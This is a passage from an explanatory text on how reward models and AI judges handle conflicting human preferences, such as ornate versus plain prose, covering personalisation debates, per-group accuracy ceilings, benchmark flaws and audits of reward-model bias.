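The method can't identify which reader holds which view. In Kim and Kim's tests, it predicted simulated users' choices about as well as ordinary pooling did. Its bell-shaped version also describes two camps poorly. The difference in score between ornate and plain prose averages 0.27 across groups A and B, with a standard deviation of 1.12. A bell curve with those values puts many people near indifference, although nobody in the example is there.

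Comparisons between the two styles also can't show which one is divisive. If every reader's score for plain prose is set to zero, all the disagreement appears in the scores for ornate prose. If ornate prose is set to zero instead, the same choices make all the disagreement appear in the scores for plain prose. A cautious rule would therefore penalise whichever style wasn't set to zero.

Fang and colleagues help with this problem by labeling each output separately for whether it passes a low and a high quality threshold. On RewardBench, adding these labels raised the accuracy of models trained on MultiPref from 71.7% with soft-label pooling to between 78% and 82%. On PPE-P, however, two of the three versions with labels did worse than pooling. The labels came from other AI models, so some of the improvement may reflect those models' knowledge rather than a better estimate of disagreement.

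A simpler approach is to predict the share of people who would choose each passage. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to do this. One of their methods shows the judge a single vote $y$, which is 1 or 0, and rewards its predicted share $p$ by

$$1 - (p - y)^2.$$

If the true share is $s$, the average reward is $1 - s(1-p)^2 - (1-s)p^2$, which is highest when $p = s$. The judge therefore maximizes its average reward by reporting 55% when 55% of people would choose the ornate passage, even though it never receives more than one vote on a pair.

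For one judge, this training reduced the typical error in the predicted share from about 35 percentage points to 28. Adjusting only the confidence of the untrained judge's answers reduced it to 29. Some error was unavoidable because the researchers estimated each true share from only ten votes. Those votes came from Google's Gemini playing randomly chosen characters, so the experiment measures how well a judge can match a simulated panel.

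This method did better with 50,000 votes spread over 50,000 pairs than another training method did with the same number of votes on 5,000 pairs, ten per pair. That is useful advice for predicting vote shares, but a developer who suspects that the audience includes opposed communities still needs many people to judge the same pairs.

Like any anonymous total, a predicted share can't distinguish raters who are indifferent from raters who disagree with each other. But the developer can use it to identify pairs with a nearly even split, and the software could then ask the reader which style they want.

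### The arguments over personalisation

Of the methods here, only separate models and inferred tastes can satisfy most of both groups. Critics say these methods may stereotype people, weaken shared standards and expose private information.

A system that infers readers' tastes might stereotype them, for example by giving someone plain prose because of their age, accent or schooling. Such guesses are insulting and often useless. In the earlier example, education put 61% of people in the right group, but using it to choose each reader's style would satisfy only 55.5% of people, compared with 55% if everyone got ornate prose. Learning from five choices by each reader would raise the figure to 70%. Stereotyping is therefore a strong objection to guessing from traits and a weaker one to learning from choices. Readers should still be able to see and change what the system has inferred.

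If everyone gets a different model, shared standards are lost, and regulators and researchers will find it harder to check how the product behaves. Gârbacea replies that developers can personalise style, tone and length while keeping facts and safety rules the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between and need extra safeguards. This answer works well for explanations and emails but less well for fiction, where style is part of the work. If one person reads a plain version of a story and another reads an ornate one, they have less in common to discuss.

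**Privacy and manipulation.** Gârbacea acknowledges that software can infer political views or health conditions from seemingly harmless preferences, and that a company could use a detailed profile to steer someone's opinions. She recommends collecting little data and letting people delete it. She argues that pooled models also steer people, by making their views more alike, and cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. That shows pooling has a drawback, but it doesn't make personal profiles safer. For a preference about ornament, a developer can avoid most of the danger by storing one setting that the reader controls.

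Critics also say that personalisation brings too little benefit because pooled models already satisfy most users. Gârbacea answers that an average can hide a badly served minority, and that people can't miss a better version they have never seen. But in the two-year follow-up to PRISM, people only marginally preferred the personalised model to the pooled one. The benefit probably depends on how strongly people's tastes conflict, so a developer should measure that conflict before building a personalised system.

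The right method also depends on whether readers can receive different texts:

| Diagnosis | Suitable method | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Pool every vote with soft labels, and collect more votes on close pairs | Separate models would treat mistakes as tastes |
| Unrelated tastes | Infer each reader's taste; for a shared text, combine the features that different readers like | Pooling may neglect what a minority cares about |
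| Opposed communities, with a text for each reader | Let readers choose between separate models, or infer their taste from several choices | Readers in the wrong group get the style they dislike |
| Opposed communities, with one text for everyone | Name the audience and set the weights or jury seats openly, or test a compromise on both groups | One group loses, or the compromise pleases neither |

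## Checking whose taste a finished reward model has

Even a carefully built reward model may not share its target audience's taste. The annotators may have differed from the audience, one group may have supplied too many of the labels, or the network may have had leanings before it saw any labels. A developer can audit the finished model in three steps:

1. Measure how often it predicts each group's choices in each genre, using pairs and people absent from the training data.
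2. Put a human ceiling beside every score.
3. Search for features that the model rewards and one group dislikes.

### Accuracy for each group

Suppose a reward model trained on equal numbers of labels from groups A and B gives the ornate passage the higher score in every pair.

| Whose choices | Choices the model predicts | Most that any single score could predict |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 80% |
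| Group B | 30% | 70% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 55% | 55% |

The model predicts group A's choices as well as any model could, but it predicts group B's correctly only 30% of the time, which is worse than chance. From the overall figure alone, the model would seem to have learned almost nothing. The 30% is more informative than a score near 50%, because reversing the model's choices would predict group B correctly 70% of the time.

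The ceilings are below 100% because people within each group disagree. If two members of a group agree with probability $W$, no model can predict more of the group's individual choices than

$$\frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{W - \frac12}{2}}.$$

General readers agreed about 55% of the time on the quality of prompted AI prose, which gives the 66% limit used earlier to judge LitBench's reward model. For expert readers, Chakrabarty and colleagues report a kappa of 0.41 on quality. Given how often the experts chose the AI text, that corresponds to about 77% agreement and a limit of about 87%. A reward model that scored 65% with both groups would be nearly as good as possible for general readers but mediocre for experts.

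### A ceiling that includes the designer's own vote

The ceiling itself is easy to get wrong. Zhu and colleagues had designers rank AI-generated graphic designs and tested nine existing systems against the majority verdict of five designers. Three were image scorers, and six were general AI models that can process images, used as judges. The nine systems agreed with the majority on 49.9% to 54.3% of 4,320 pairs. The paper compares these rates with a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%, meant to show how well one designer predicts the others.

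However, the formula behind that ceiling counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority. Five designers who tossed coins would score 68.75%, not 50%. The paper's vote counts are enough to redo the calculation, comparing each designer with the other four and counting a tie as half right:

| Vote | Share of pairs | Own vote included | Own vote left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
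| 4 to 1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 to 2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| **Average** | | **74.1%** | **60.2%** |

When five designers vote three to two, each designer in the majority is compared with four others who are tied, and each designer in the minority is compared with four others who voted three to one against their choice. Only 30% of these comparisons therefore count as agreement.

With the correction, a small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on their designers' choices is about as good as one designer. It matched the majority 61.1% of the time, which they describe as 13 points below the human ceiling. A model could still do better than one designer. If designers' preferences were equally strong on every pair, a perfect model of their shared taste would match a five-person majority about 83% of the time.

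The six AI judges scored poorly mainly because they often chose an image for its position. When the researchers swapped the two images, the judges chose the same side again in 44% to 87% of pairs, which the researchers counted as half right. On the remaining pairs, the judges agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time.

One scorer, LAION-Aesthetics, matched the designers on only 41.1% of 480 pairs that tested whether an image contained the text specified in its prompt. Zhu and colleagues point out that this scorer never receives the prompt, but that alone would produce agreement near 50%. The shortfall is unlikely to be luck, even though the 480 pairs came from only 80 prompts. The scorer probably favoured features that tend to accompany badly rendered text.

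### A genre with eleven pairs

Per-genre scores can mislead when each genre has few pairs. *Beyond Correctness* tested seven reward models and 14 AI judges on its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres. The four conventional reward models, which output only a score, averaged 52.7% accuracy, and the judges averaged about 54%.

The paper contrasts these results with 81.8% for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose, but that figure is one model's English score. The three generative models averaged about 65% across both languages, and one of them scored 50.3% in Chinese. The conventional models varied too. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% in English, far too high to be chance on 1,200 pairs.

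The lowest score for a conventional model was 18.2%, by AceMath-7B on Chinese poetry. AceMath was built for mathematics, so nobody should expect much from it on poems, but 18.2% would suggest that it had learned the reverse of the annotators' taste. Almost every figure in that column is a multiple of one eleventh. This suggests that there were only 11 pairs, although the paper says each category has at least 20 in each language. AceMath would then have got two right. The probability of two or fewer correct guesses out of 11 is

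$$\frac{1 + 11 + 55}{2^{11}} \approx 3.3\%.$$

If all 21 systems had guessed on Chinese poetry, about 0.7 of them would have done this badly on average, so one such result is unremarkable. The two tables contain 336 genre scores. If every system had guessed on every genre, about 17 of those scores would still pass the usual 5% test for a real effect.

The tables also seem to contain a copying error. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in seven genres, and 48.0% and 49.0% in the eighth, while most of their Chinese scores differ. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reprints the row as Skywork-Gemma's. The test would have to be run again to find out how either model handles English writing.

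### Do the AI judges share an opposed taste?

In English scriptwriting, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%, and the average was 32%. There seem to have been 23 pairs, of which three judges each got only four right. A judge guessing at random would get four or fewer right 0.13% of the time. If all the judges guessed independently, the chance of at least 13 of them scoring below half would be about 0.1%.

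But AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39, which made nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. With these correlations, the correction used earlier for repeated comparisons by the same people makes the 14 judges worth between 2.3 and 3.8 independent ones. An average of 32% would still be unlikely to arise by luck. If the judges were so alike that they counted as a single judge, though, the chance of a score that low would be about 5%.

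The judges therefore probably disagreed with the annotators systematically, but they did not necessarily have the opposite taste in scripts. On Chinese scriptwriting, 13 of the same 14 judges scored above 50%, although that set had only about 11 pairs and different annotators.

The annotators and the judges also had different instructions. The annotators' guidelines for scripts mentioned stage directions, sound effects and props, while the judges' instructions mentioned only creativity, style and emotional resonance. A script full of stage directions could therefore win with the annotators and lose with the judges, even if their tastes were the same. To separate the effect of taste from that of instructions, a researcher could give the judges the annotators' guidelines and have them compare a few hundred new pairs of scripts.

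Because AI judges share errors, a developer can't replace human readers in the audit by adding more judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Judges can also favour AI writing:

- In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first. An AI judge gave them a rating of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's reviews.
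- In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people found human and AI stories similar on nine of 11 measures of creativity. An AI judge gave every AI story a perfect score on several of them.
- *StoryAlign* reports that one AI scoring method picked the better of two AI stories 94% of the time, but managed only 54% when one story was human.

The last result also shows why the audit should use the kind of text the product will handle. A reward model's high score on pairs of AI stories is weak evidence of how it will treat a human author's work.

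### How benchmarks remove disagreement

WritingPreferenceBench could not show whose taste a reward model has, even with thousands of pairs in every genre, because its makers trained the annotators to judge alike. Four people annotated the English texts and seven the Chinese ones. Each had eight hours of training, in which they practised on 50 examples with agreed answers and discussed their disagreements. Under the guidelines, they also had to consider whether a text sacrificed fluency to "overly ornate or complex sentences". Members of group A who applied that criterion would have to mark down some of the prose they love.

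The benchmark's makers then kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 3. This removes close calls and hides any dissent on the pairs that remain. In the running example, a panel with two members of group A and one of group B would favour the ornate passage 74% of the time. Replacing one member of A with one from B would reduce that to 43%. The "correct" answer therefore depends on who sat on the panel, which the final label doesn't show.

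A model that scores 52.7% could therefore have learned no taste or another audience's taste. To tell which, a developer needs votes from people in each group who have not been taught a common standard, with an identifier for each person.

Length is another problem. The paper describes the texts in each pair as matched for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians were closer, at about 962 and 792. A model that favoured longer texts might score well, so a developer should report the score of a rule that always picks the longer text. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and repeats the claim that their lengths match.

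### Searching for features one group dislikes

Accuracy shows that a reward model fails a group but not why. To find the cause, a developer can change one feature of a text and see whether the score changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the first rewrite with the second, rather than with the original answer, because rewriting could itself affect the score.

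Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three AI judges. The models' and judges' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of cases overall. For the reward models, the rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists.

The models still exaggerated people's preference for lists. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. In the experiment, models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time. We should expect some increase from any scoring system, because it always picks the higher-scoring answer, however narrow the lead.

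To audit a reward model's taste, the developer should count each group's votes separately instead of taking a single majority. A reward model that always prefers the ornate rewrite exaggerates group A's preference and contradicts group B's. If both groups had mostly rejected the ornate version, the model would have learned a preference that few people shared.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find features that the developer has not thought of. The method examines pairs on which the reward model and people disagree, proposes explanations, tests them by changing the feature in both directions, and keeps those that pass. A developer could run it once with group A's choices and once with group B's, then look for features that appear in only one set of results.

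Test pairs can show a reward model's preference for a feature only if the two responses differ in that feature. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), the use of bold and italics was relevant to 60% of comparisons in general arena data but only 2% in PRISM. An audit based on PRISM could easily miss a strong preference for bold text.

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the LAION-Aesthetics scorer by running it on about 330,000 artworks. Researchers often treat a score of 6.5 out of 10 as the threshold for a high-quality image. The scorer rated 208 of 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès, known for realistic French cityscapes, at or above that threshold, but only one of 762 works by Picasso and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings.

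Taylor and colleagues then traced where this taste might have come from. About 60% of the training images came from a website for photography competitions. Most of the rest were AI images rated by enthusiasts, 50 of whom supplied 87.4% of those ratings. The smallest set contained images that 18 volunteers had rated to help the scorer judge text in pictures. The scorer later did worst on this task with Zhu's designers. LAION's founder weighted the three sets according to his own taste.

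This history makes a bias towards photorealistic images plausible, but it doesn't prove the cause. The researchers also collected no new human ratings of the artworks. Their audit shows what the scorer rewards, but a developer would still have to ask photographers and admirers of abstract art to find out which of them it serves.

### Whose opinions reward models reflect

Outsiders can seldom trace a reward model's taste to the people who annotated its training data. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that little is known about who annotates most reward datasets. Some researchers instead compare the models' scores with the opinions that different groups gave in surveys.

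Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models questions from US opinion surveys and had them score every possible answer. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but ranking the groups by how well each model matched them gave similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling a model which group to answer for barely improved the match.

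These results are surprising, since crowd workers tend to be well educated, and the method may partly explain them. The percentages depend on the scale of the scores. If one answer scores 0.2 points higher than another, the split is 55% to 45%. Multiplying every score by ten would make it 88% to 12% without changing how the model ranks the answers. A model with small gaps between its scores will therefore seem to match any group whose opinions are evenly divided. To rule this out, a researcher could rescale each model's scores to fit the whole population's answers before comparing groups. Most of the data date from 2024, so newer models may give different results.

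Other researchers look for values that no survey covers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Models with similar training gave very different rankings, and some gave very low scores to words for particular identity groups.

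Part of a reward model's taste comes from the language model it started as. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues compared reward models based on Meta's Llama with others based on Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based ones did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The same difference appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. It was also present in the original language models, before any training on preferences.

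A reward model's scores can also depend on who the prompt describes. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a reward model scored the same response about 0.24 higher on average when the prompt described a white or male person. A constant bonus like this has no effect on training that only compares responses to the same prompt. But the model also gave higher scores to responses tailored to the person described, which does affect such training. A developer should therefore check whether describing the reader changes which of two passages scores higher, as well as whether it raises or lowers both scores.

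To find out how much of a preference for ornate prose comes from the annotators, a developer can train two reward models on the same labels, starting from different language models, and test both on groups A and B. If only one favours ornate prose, recruiting different annotators may not be the best fix. The developer could instead switch to the other language model, or collect more comparisons of plain and ornate passages and test again.
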